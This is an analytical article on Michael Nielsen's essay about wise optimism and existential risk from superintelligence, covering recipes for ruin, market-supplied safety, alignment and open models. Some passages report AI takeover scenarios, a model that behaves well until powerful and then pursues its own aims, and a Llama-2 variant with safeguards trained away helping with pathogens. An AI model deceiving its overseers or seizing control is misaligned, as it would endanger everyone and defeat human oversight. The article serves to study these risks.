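# Michael Nielsen's "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?"

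## The essay and the danger it starts from

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) is a long essay by Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer. It is about how a civilization can keep benefiting from science and technology while protecting itself from their dangers, above all artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nielsen thinks ASI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. He still wants to be an optimist, and he wrote the essay to find out whether he could be one without fooling himself.

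On his website, Nielsen describes himself as a scientist who helped pioneer quantum computing and the modern open science movement, which presses researchers to share their work more freely. He also writes on metascience, the study of how scientific institutions work and can be improved. *Michael Nielsen's notebook* lists him as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a research organization with the motto "The future, faster." Between 2011 and 2015 he wrote a free online textbook on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Nielsen (2026) says in *Which Future?*, the text of a talk at Astera, that Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit the book with helping to draw them into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks.

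The essay came out of what Nielsen calls a personal crisis. In the second half of the 2010s he began to doubt the wisdom of working on AI, and later of working on science and technology at all. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI and taking his textbook offline. In 2024 these steps seemed short-sighted and reflexive to him, though he withdrew the textbook two years later. A question prompted by his colleague Catherine Olsson changed his mood: can someone stay optimistic while believing that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) may well discover the means to destroy civilization?

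Nielsen describes the essay as a "report on partial progress". Part 1 sets out the danger and the quarrel between people who want to speed up work on ASI and people who want to stop it. In Part 2 he imagines what a good posthuman future might hold, because he thinks that people who imagine only bad futures will probably get one. Part 3 covers how societies produce safety, where they produce too little of it, and how they might develop safety and technical capabilities together, which he calls "coceleration".

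Nielsen uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks, such as composing music, editing a magazine, doing mathematics or repairing cars, at least about as well as an intelligent person. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) could rapidly learn to do nearly all such tasks far better. He excludes tasks that people already do almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and admits that "better" is hard to define for poetry. His example of a narrow superintelligence is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any human. In 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that ASI was one to three decades away. His argument does not depend on the date, or on whether today's language models lead to ASI.

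### What an ordinary person can do

The essay begins its argument with a graph of two curves that spread apart as human understanding grows. One shows how much good an ordinary individual or small group can do with the technology available to them, and the other shows how much damage they can do. Nielsen stresses "ordinary" because the leaders of great powers have been able to wreck civilization for decades, and he is worried about everyone else. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, which was horrific but did not threaten humanity. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now. A horizontal line on the graph marks the level at which an individual could do catastrophic harm to humanity, and Nielsen asks whether the damage curve will ever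 reach it.

The two curves rise together because both depend on the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics underlies modern materials, semiconductors and much of molecular biology, as well as nuclear weapons. Nielsen takes this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely connected for anyone to separate them. ASI would bend both curves sharply upward, since it would speed up the discovery of both useful and harmful techniques.

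The graph has no units or data and proves nothing. In 2026 Nielsen called such graphs "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". The graph also appears to conflict with the long decline in violence over the same centuries when individuals' power grew most. Nielsen raises this difficulty himself and answers it by looking at how societies supply safety. The graph still isolates one possibility for closer study, a technology above the line.

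### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. To explore whether any exist, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, imagined asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that destroys the world. The oracle lets Nielsen first consider whether such a recipe exists, leaving aside whether an ASI could find it.

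His best illustration is Ice-9, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself. One crystal in the sea would freeze the oceans. Ice-9 shows that a world-ending device need not contain much energy, because it could set off a process that spreads by itself. The standard rebuttal is that if such a crystal were possible, the random jostling of water molecules would have produced it long ago. Nielsen accepts that this makes an accident unlikely, but he finds it less reassuring about deliberate design, because chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, and someone who understood water deeply would not search at random.

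Nielsen's real-life example is the nuclear bomb, in which two inert lumps of metal, brought together in the right way, destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, yet he was sure the bomb would never go off. Competent people could not see that such a bomb was possible until they had learned a lot of new physics. The bomb is not a recipe for ruin, because the material for it is scarce and expensive, but nobody chose the physics that makes it so.

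In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a thought experiment on this piece of luck. He imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough for a nuclear explosion. Some people would evade bans on physics, and governments could not confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

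Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

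Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" overlaps with Bostrom's black ball but is narrower, because it covers only what ordinary people could carry out. A black ball doesn't have to be cheap or simple. Bostrom also counts military inventions that reward whoever strikes first, and profitable processes with ruinous side effects. Nielsen finds the urn metaphor misleading, partly because a ball has a fixed color, while a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. He concedes that "recipe" has the same fault, and that shades of gray express degrees of danger better.

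The surroundings matter in two ways. A pathogen that would devastate one population may pass almost unnoticed through another that has immunity. The order of discovery counts too: long-range missiles mean one thing in a world that already has an effective shield and another in a world without one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sketches a planet where fire itself would be the recipe for ruin. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never see a fire until they had learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, and then one spark could burn the whole surface. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

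Some recipes for ruin might be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies and defenses exist. Nielsen calls these "dominant". An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he thinks it implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of an easily made "grey goo", a tiny self-copying agent that remakes its environment. Microbes did something similar about 2.4 billion years ago, when they began to release oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the life then on Earth. The only protection against a dominant recipe is to keep people from developing the branches of science that lead to it.

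The sharpest disagreement is over whether every dangerous technology has an antidote. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, argues that they do, such as vaccines and better protective equipment against engineered disease, or stronger or more scattered buildings against cheap bombs. If every black ball has at least one antidote, more people drawing more balls improves the odds of having the antidote in time. That reasoning is sound, but a dominant recipe is by definition one without an antidote, so the argument assumes that dominant recipes don't exist, which is the point in dispute. The entry defends this assumption by pointing out how few black balls there could be among so many harmless inventions. This is weak support, because having many harmless inventions does not guarantee that any of them counters a particular threat.

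### What the argument assumes

The case for treating ASI as an existential risk rests on three premises.

1. Recipes for ruin, including dominant ones, probably exist, and people or machines are likely to find some if discovery continues under present institutions.
2. ASI would greatly hasten their discovery.
3. It matters little whether a human or a machine then uses them.

If all three hold, engineers could keep every ASI perfectly obedient and the danger would remain.

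Nielsen argues that the danger of an ASI does not depend on whether a person is directing it. An obedient ASI serving the Aum Shinrikyo cult could do as much harm as a rogue one, and a malicious person could probably use any power that would let a rogue machine take over the world. This argument is persuasive about the size of the harm but less so about its likelihood, because a machine with its own aims is one more actor that could cause harm, while an obedient machine might at least refuse some requests.

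Nielsen believes his claims about the existence of the recipes and the effect of ASI on their discovery, but he assumes them rather than proving them. He tells readers who cannot accept them even for the sake of argument that the essay has little to offer them. He writes that a full defense would require conveying an entire expert culture. Matter has repeatedly surprised physicists and chemists, and he suspects that economists find the danger hard to believe because they lack that experience. This may explain why people disagree, but it is not evidence about who is right. The surprises he lists, from fire to fission, show that nature has unsuspected powers, but none of them was a recipe for ruin. Nielsen himself grants that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt detailed claims about materials and reactions, rather than an intuition about nuclear weapons.

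Nielsen explains the lack of detail in his case with three "persuasion paradoxes", which he set out most fully in his 2023 notes on ASI. The most direct way to prove the danger would be to describe a workable path to extinction, and publishing one would create the danger. This excuses leaving out the details, but it also means that outsiders can infer almost nothing from the omission, since the warnings would be just as vague if no such path existed.

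Another difficulty is that a strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming would lead people to prevent it. Nielsen gives the example of climate change, where better understanding has helped drive investment in renewable energy. But this example counts against his point, because climate scientists made their case in detail and their evidence stayed good after people began to act on it. The paradox undermines only the forecast that disaster will come, which a warning does not need.

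The paradox Nielsen considers most serious concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI). If a person can describe a path to ruin in detail, then by definition finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so nobody can give examples of the discoveries that only an ASI would make. This is correct, and as Nielsen says, it also limits skeptics, who can't survey those discoveries and pronounce them harmless.

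The paradoxes explain why much of the evidence is missing, but they don't replace it, and they make the broad claim hard to test. Nielsen accepts that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, since it covers all possible future technologies. Narrower claims are easier to test. In 1946 physicists could investigate whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because someone had proposed a specific mechanism, and they concluded that it would not. By 2026 Nielsen had moved somewhat toward narrower claims, preferring to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 nobody could threaten human survival. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since made it plausible that smaller actors could cause world-changing destruction. Researchers can estimate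 how the cost and difficulty of mass destruction change over time, though even a steady fall would not prove that it ends in a recipe for ruin.

### Would superintelligence speed up discovery?

The most substantial objection to the idea that ASI would speed up the discovery of such recipes is that science is held back by things other than intelligence. Experiments take time, instruments cost money, and many facts are accidents of history that no one can deduce. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, someone would have to examine human cells to learn that they use DNA. On this view, even a large number of AIs far smarter than Einstein might help surprisingly little.

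Nielsen, who has spent much of his career on how science advances, takes the objection seriously. In the 2023 notes he distinguishes three barriers. Some thoughts may be hard even for an ASI. Some discoveries need resources as well as cleverness, as when physicists had to build a giant accelerator to find the Higgs boson. Others need observation, especially in medicine, climate science and psychology. He replies that ASI would remove many of today's bottlenecks, though new ones would then appear. Robots can collect data faster than people. Where accurate theories already exist, thought alone can produce major advances, as it did when mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key. He expects that many more such phenomena remain to be found in existing theories.

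Both sides can find support in the history of science. In the interview *Michael Nielsen – How science actually progresses*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves when, in 1838, they first measured the apparent shift of the stars that this motion causes. The check was extremely slow to arrive, and science went ahead without it. Nielsen adds that science gets stuck where existing methods stop working, so no fixed procedure will produce the next insight and many people have to try different ideas. That is a reason not to expect a smooth acceleration, but large numbers of tireless artificial researchers might be good at trying different ideas.

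The objection is therefore weakest in mathematics and computing, which need no laboratory, and strongest in the life sciences, where so much depends on observed detail. Even in the life sciences, though, AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its successors have become useful for designing new proteins. Experts Nielsen consulted disagree about how far such design will go, and in February 2026 he saw only "very early signs" of a general acceleration. A modest speed-up would be enough to make dangerous discoveries happen sooner, but his more alarming conclusions depend on a large one.

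### A century of problems in one year

In the November 2026 note that replaced *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen (2026) asks readers to suppose that ASI makes technology advance 100 times faster while social progress and social defenses keep their old pace. At that rate, a century of invention takes a year. He imagines all the technological problems of the 20th century arriving in 1901: the atomic and hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, chemical and biological weapons, the ozone hole, acid rain, and climate change. Another set, just as hard, follows in 1902, and others in 1903 and 1904. The century's wonders would have come early too, but Nielsen believes that such a world would still have been extraordinarily unstable and eventually liable to collapse, because the treaties and institutions that contained the real problems took decades to build.

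The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, a post on the site Digressions Impressions, agrees with most of this but resists despair. Several of these problems overlapped, and global society managed them at the same time despite deep political and ideological divisions. It helped that a few imperial superpowers, in which science had high status, could tell others what to do. The blogger concludes that handling many grave threats at once is very hard but possible, but is unsure whether there is enough time and leadership, and has little faith in the present leadership of the United States.

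The reply shows that the number of simultaneous threats is not decisive. It is a weaker answer to the speed at which they arrive, because the successes it relies on took decades, and nescio13 leaves the question of time open. The thought experiment has another weakness, which is that some of its problems could not arrive in a year. The ozone hole and climate change came from emissions that built up over decades, and inventing refrigerants or engines sooner would not by itself make those emissions build up faster. The scenario is most convincing for weapons, which have no such delay.

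The argument depends mostly, though, on defenses not improving. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* instead assumes that antidotes speed up along with dangers, so faster progress shortens each period of vulnerability. That could be true for a vaccine or a software repair. Nielsen's counterexample is the match, which costs about a cent. In 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including building materials, inspections, alarms and the enforcement of fire codes. An ASI might design a better alarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to install it in every building.

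## Why markets and aligned AI may not supply enough safety

Nielsen calls a second heuristic "Kumbaya", after the campfire song. It is based on the long decline in violence over the same centuries in which ordinary people gained power to do harm. On this view, people learned to cooperate faster than they learned to destroy. Shared norms, better institutions and wider sympathy limited the harm an individual could actually do, even as tools grew more dangerous. If the trend went far enough, people and machines might come to care for one another so much that none would seriously harm another. Nielsen compares this to the point in evolution when single cells stopped competing and joined into bodies.

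Nielsen thinks the picture only slightly exaggerates recent history, and that Genghis Khan would be amazed at how peacefully people now live. But this record is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because average harm can fall while the chance of an enormous disaster grows. Daily life became safer in many countries during the Cold War, yet Nielsen points out that at least twice, one man's decision (Stanislav Petrov's, and Vasili Arkhipov's) stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange.

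The Kumbaya picture treats safety as something people make, so Nielsen speaks of the "supply of safety", the total protection that a society's institutions, norms and technologies produce. He acknowledges that the term sounds odd, since safety has no unit. It is useful because a supply can run short, and we can then ask who produces it and what would make them produce more. The supply depends heavily on what Nielsen calls the "safety loop", the process by which a society notices a harm or threat and corrects for it.

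### Jets and refrigerators

The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three Comets soon broke up in the air. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer jets. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen blamed the Comet's square windows, then published a correction after a reader told him that this was a common misreading of the accident report. The crashes did lead de Havilland to strengthen the cabin and its openings against metal fatigue, so the Comet is still an example of market pressure improving safety. Airline customers are the people at risk, crashes are obvious, and the manufacturer loses money at once. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

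Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. He said he would turn the seats to face backward, which is very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the demand for safety is in aviation. The example also shows that this demand has limits, since the airline leaves out a known safety improvement because passengers dislike it.

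The market made refrigerators safer for customers but caused a new problem. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and no one buying a refrigerator had a reason to pay to prevent it. Governments stepped in with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified. Commercial interest also helped. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, hesitated but then supported switching to substitutes, which it had begun looking for more than a decade earlier and expected to sell. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have done so well if Du Pont had fought them.

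Companies supply safety well when a product quickly harms its buyers and they can see the cause. They supply too little when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or when it is hard to measure, is spread thinly over many people, or falls on someone outside the sale. Nobody owns the ozone layer, so nobody could charge for damage to it. Nielsen also includes harm to norms and values, which is one reason he finds the economists' word "externalities" too narrow. He calls safety "market-supplied" when companies have a short-term commercial interest in providing it, and "non-market" when they don't. Many car companies, for example, long opposed seat-belt laws.

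Most of the dangers Nielsen fears from ASI are the kind companies neglect. They may stay hidden inside the models for years, they arise from the progress of a whole field, and they come from the same knowledge as the benefits. Treaties have dealt with similar dangers before, but only after governments agreed the threat was real. There is no such agreement about ASI, and Nielsen accuses some companies of spreading doubt because it suits them.

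nescio13 thinks it unfortunate that Nielsen organizes his case around markets and their alternative. Much of the safety that markets seem to supply, the blogger argues, is the effect of legal, technical and political institutions that learned to put the costs on whoever could prevent the harm. Certifying aircraft, investigating crashes and writing the findings into law are separate tasks, and a society has to learn how to do each one. The Comet supports this objection. Falling sales could tell rival manufacturers that passengers were afraid, but it took an accident investigation to tell them why the cabins had failed.

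The objection is historically right, and Nielsen partly accepts it. He mentions that markets often had "a regulatory assist", and he hopes that new rules, such as a tax on dangerous AI, would lead companies to supply safety they now neglect. His distinction is still useful for asking whether, under present rules, a company that could prevent a particular harm loses money if it fails to. It does after a plane crash, but if someone causes a catastrophe years from now with an AI model downloaded today, the model's maker may well lose nothing. Changing the law could change that, so "non-market" describes a gap in today's institutions that legislators can narrow.

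### Aligning a civilization

Nielsen uses "the Alignment Problem" more broadly than AI researchers, who usually mean the task of getting an AI system to do what people want. He means the problem of how to get a civilization to practice differential technological development while preserving liberal values. Bostrom defines differential technological development as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial and protective ones. Preserving liberal values rules out, for instance, a police state that keeps everyone safe by forbidding research. In 2026 Nielsen put the problem more simply, asking how a civilization can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself without giving up humane values.

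No civilization solves this problem permanently, because new technologies keep raising it. Nielsen argues that even a society of machines that had wiped out humanity would face it, since something would have to stop the machines from turning on one another. The refrigerator story is a small-scale example, because the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases and governments had to negotiate again.

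The CFC story also shows a weakness in the definition of protective technology. When CFCs were new, a sensible committee would have classed them as protective because they replaced a poison. Nielsen admits his terms are loose and expects to tighten them by working through cases, but no definition would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer in advance. A civilization that tries to favor protective technologies will sometimes choose wrongly, so it also needs a fast safety loop to catch its mistakes.

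### The case against relying on technical alignment

Technical alignment means making an AI system act as its user intends and within some collective notion of acceptable action. Nielsen compares the first part to a car whose steering works, and the second to a car that isn't too loud, dirty or fast. He thinks that even if engineers fully solved both, humanity might still plausibly die out. He sharpened this argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025), the text of a talk he gave that April, and extended it in 2026. The argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

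Nielsen begins by noting that an obedient AI system can serve a malicious user, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Technical alignment is meant to make systems both follow instructions and refuse such users. Nielsen doubts that the refusals will hold, because people disagree about what a system should refuse. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge, and many open-source developers won't either. He also distrusts a few companies building their values into a system that everyone consults, which reminds him of George Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

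Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to be far easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, while acceptable behavior depends on a social consensus that keeps shifting. He overstates the contrast, because a malicious user also needs a system that reliably does what it is told, and getting one is an alignment problem too. But such a user doesn't have to build anything if a capable model without refusals is already available.

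### How quickly unguarded models follow

Nielsen expects such models to be available because know-how spreads and costs fall. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people thought it was huge and very expensive. Four years later, many open models were far better, and some had cost relatively little to train. In San Francisco, researchers from rival labs share houses and go to the same parties, and California's law on non-compete agreements makes it easy for them to take their knowledge to a competitor. Nielsen therefore doubts that banning open models would delay this for long. He weakly favors open models because they let more people look for problems.

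Nielsen cites a 2023 hackathon as evidence that a model's safeguards are easy to remove. There, a version of the open model Llama-2 with its safeguards trained away gave participants far more help toward obtaining a dangerous pathogen than the standard version did.

Llama-2 is now long out of date. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, were only months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical lag of about four months, both on an index from the research group Epoch AI and on Mozilla's own estimate, which is based on the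 length of tasks models can complete. By Mozilla's estimate, open models were also improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models.

Such figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against tracking the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They still judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If dangerous abilities spread at about the same rate as ordinary ones, the refusals built into a closed product keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for about three to six months.

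Developers can also try to limit the danger by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Nielsen describes how the Arc Institute did this with its biology model Evo 2, excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The model then performed poorly on such viruses, but its developers warned that further training might undo the safeguard.

This is the best supported of his premises. But it depends on choices as well as technology, because the large companies that make the leading open models could stop releasing them, and governments could forbid their release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

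### Does alignment speed up the race?

Nielsen also argues that alignment makes AI products more attractive and so brings ASI closer. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this public failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of suppressing such behavior. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race toward ASI backed by enormous sums of money. In a postscript to the 2025 talk, Nielsen writes that, in his view, many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately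 hopes he is wrong.

The history makes it plausible that alignment speeds up AI, but we can't tell from one product launch how much later the race would have started without RLHF. The claim is also in tension with Nielsen's view that the market will always supply plenty of alignment work. If a company can easily replace any alignment researcher who leaves, one researcher's decision to stay or leave has little effect on how fast AI advances. This supports his milder conclusion, that one more person can do more good on neglected kinds of safety, but it doesn't show that the person does harm by working on alignment.

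The market neglects some alignment work, by Nielsen's own standard. He expects companies to do too little about harms that come late and are hard to see. A model that behaved well until it was powerful, and only then pursued its own aims, would please customers for years before causing such a harm. Nielsen accepts that technical alignment and market-supplied safety overlap only partly, but his advice to avoid alignment work mostly doesn't address the part that the market neglects.

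### Matches and fire codes

Nielsen's last premise is that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, not of the system alone. His example is again the one-cent match that takes hundreds of billions of dollars a year to defend against. People protect cities from fire by changing the surroundings, not by designing matches that arsonists can't use. By an estimate Nielsen cites, fire protection and fire losses together cost the United States about 1.9% of its economic output in 2014. He calls the work of making the surroundings safe "external alignment". He dislikes the usual word, "governance", because governments don't decide the laws of physics. External alignment is slower and more expensive than adjusting a product, and the market rewards it less.

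Safety clearly depends on a system's surroundings, but people can dispute how much the system's design contributes. Safety matches, which light only on a prepared strip, prevent some accidents but not arson, so Nielsen is right that for matches most of the protection has to come from outside. The design of an AI system could contribute more because, unlike a match, the system can refuse a request, alert someone to it, and help design safety rules.

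External alignment also has a limit. It works against fire because people can defend against fire, at a price, but they may have no defense against a dominant recipe for ruin. Nielsen concedes in a note that there may be few environments, or none, in which ASI is safe. In that case, a machine's refusal to look for such a recipe could be worth more than any change to the world around it.

### Replies to the 2025 talk

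One reader of the talk suggested building in such a refusal by aligning ASI with the principle of not developing technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. The reader pointed out that people have often seen dangers early. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, although nobody has made one. An ASI should be at least as good at foreseeing harm. This would make technical alignment a means of differential technological development, and it is a good answer for any system that keeps the principle. But open models follow closed ones quickly, which is a reason to doubt that every system would keep it.

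Another reader argued that the measures Nielsen prefers would protect humanity only temporarily, while an aligned ASI could do so permanently and better than any human institution. That protection might have serious drawbacks. A second commenter replied that the ASI would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. A third answered that people could instruct it to leave the institutions alone and intervene only against existential threats.

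A different objection was that ASI could kill everyone without inventing anything. If robots much like today's ran most of the infrastructure and acted together, they could cut people off from what they need to live. Nielsen had presented a takeover by rogue machines as one instance of the vulnerable world. In his June 2025 postscript, he admits that this was a simplification, since the first ASI will probably be too expensive to count as a recipe for ruin, though he expects cheap ones to follow. The objection holds, because defenses against dangerous inventions would not stop this kind of takeover, while alignment might.

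Nielsen agrees that safe ASI requires aligned ASI, though some readers thought he was telling engineers not to align AI at all. He compares alignment to arm strength in an Olympic swimmer, who needs it but will swim worse if they train nothing else. He thinks alignment helps only if other safety work advances about as fast, which at present it doesn't. One respondent agreed that control isn't fundamental to whether ASI is dangerous, but considered it fundamental to deciding what people should do. On this view, companies and countries have good reason to coordinate ASI's development if people can control it, and otherwise need a different plan, such as a pause.

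Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, raised the case of a "singleton", a single power that comes to dominate the world. In that case, Byrnes argued, alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answers that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that the market will supply it. He suspects that alignment work has made a singleton less likely to arise but has also brought it closer in time.

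Much depends on how long the leader stays ahead. At today's pace, a three-month lead is far too short to shut out rivals. But if technology advanced 100 times faster, as in Nielsen's thought experiment about 1901, 93 days would bring about 25 years of ordinary progress. A company or machine that far ahead might be able to stop everyone else from building an ASI, and then its aims would matter more than how quickly the know-how spreads.

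## Wise optimism as an alternative to acceleration and to stopping

Nielsen resists pessimism, though it seems the natural response if markets supply too little safety and aligned machines can't make up the shortfall. He thinks optimists make the future because they have the drive to act. Good futures tend to come from wise optimists and bad ones from foolish optimists. A wise optimist accepts that the risk is real, works to understand it deeply, and then acts to overcome it. A foolish optimist is like someone with cancer who decides to "choose optimism", denies the diagnosis and carries on as before.

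This definition concerns how people respond to a risk, so someone can be a wise optimist and still think disaster more likely than not. One weakness of the comparison with cancer is that doctors can confirm a tumor with a biopsy, while nobody has such a test for the danger of ASI. A person who has looked at the arguments and doubts them is not in denial. Nielsen allows for this by calling the denial foolish only "if there really is" an existential risk.

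### The three camps

Nielsen contrasts accelerationists and decelerationists with a third group, the "cocelerationists", whose position he is trying to work out.

| | Is the risk real? | Will safety arrive by itself? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | No, or hardly | Yes, almost inevitably | Speed up work on ASI |
| Decelerationists | Yes | No, and little except stopping would help | Stop developing ASI |
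| Cocelerationists | Yes | No, but people can produce it with enormous effort | Develop safety and capabilities together, keeping safety sufficiently supplied |

Nielsen warns that the first two portraits are caricatures of loose movements that change quickly. He draws them mainly to separate the assumptions that people in each camp tend to combine.

Accelerationists can argue that people die when technology is delayed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. As evidence, he cites the Green Revolution, which addressed starvation, and vaccines, which addressed pandemics. He blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, which could have supplied almost unlimited carbon-free energy. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus,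 who found that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society.

These benefits are real, but Nordhaus's figure leaves out harms that also spill over to society, such as those from CFCs. The argument against delay also works only if the risk of extinction is very small. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point, counting only people alive today. Supporters of delay would have to show a reduction that large, and Andreessen would have to rule it out. He offers no argument for doing so, and only lists "existential risk" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign".

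The best-known case for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't reliably choose the systems' goals. They add that humanity can learn only from failures it survives. This is a serious challenge to Nielsen's safety loop, because a lethal ASI would leave nobody to learn from the failure the way the makers of jet airliners learned from the Comet.

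A Lawfare reviewer finds the book's thesis unproven because it remains unclear how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The last question matters most for Nielsen's position, because if weaker systems cause smaller disasters first, people will have a chance to learn from them.

Nielsen sees the same lack of imagination in both camps. Decelerationists won't accept ASI without a concrete path to safety, and accelerationists won't accept a slowdown without a concrete path to doom. The page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* on the book's website quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, who doubts that AI will cause extinction but says this may be a failure of his own imagination. Nielsen thinks neither camp's demand settles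 the matter. But wrongly going ahead is the more serious mistake, because people can usually end a needless delay but can't undo an extinction. The difference is smaller if the institutions that enforce a halt become permanent and tyrannical, which is one of his worries about too much caution.

### Coceleration and d/acc

Nielsen defines coceleration as developing both safety and capabilities, as long as safety is sufficiently well supplied. It closely resembles "d/acc", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) sums up d/acc as a decentralized and democratic acceleration of defense. He wants technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without giving a small group great power. His model is Switzerland,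 which is easy to trade with but hard to invade.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises Buterin for managing tensions instead of following a single rule such as "go faster" or "stop". Nielsen agrees that maximizing profit won't lead people to the right technologies, but notes that Buterin doesn't specify how markets should change. He adds that progress sometimes means giving a technology up, as people did with asbestos. The two differ most over threats that no technology can defend against. Nielsen takes these seriously enough to consider widespread surveillance, which Buterin fears.

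The definition of coceleration depends on the word "sufficiently", but Nielsen gives no measure of how much safety would be enough. He believes that society supplies too little non-market safety. If so, the condition isn't met today, and a consistent cocelerationist should want capabilities to slow down until safety catches up. For now, then, coceleration is closer to stopping than its name suggests. Nielsen's endorsement is cautious. Eighteen months before finishing the essay, he was instinctively a decelerationist, and by the end he considered coceleration a possible option worth developing in detail.

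### Imagination before prediction

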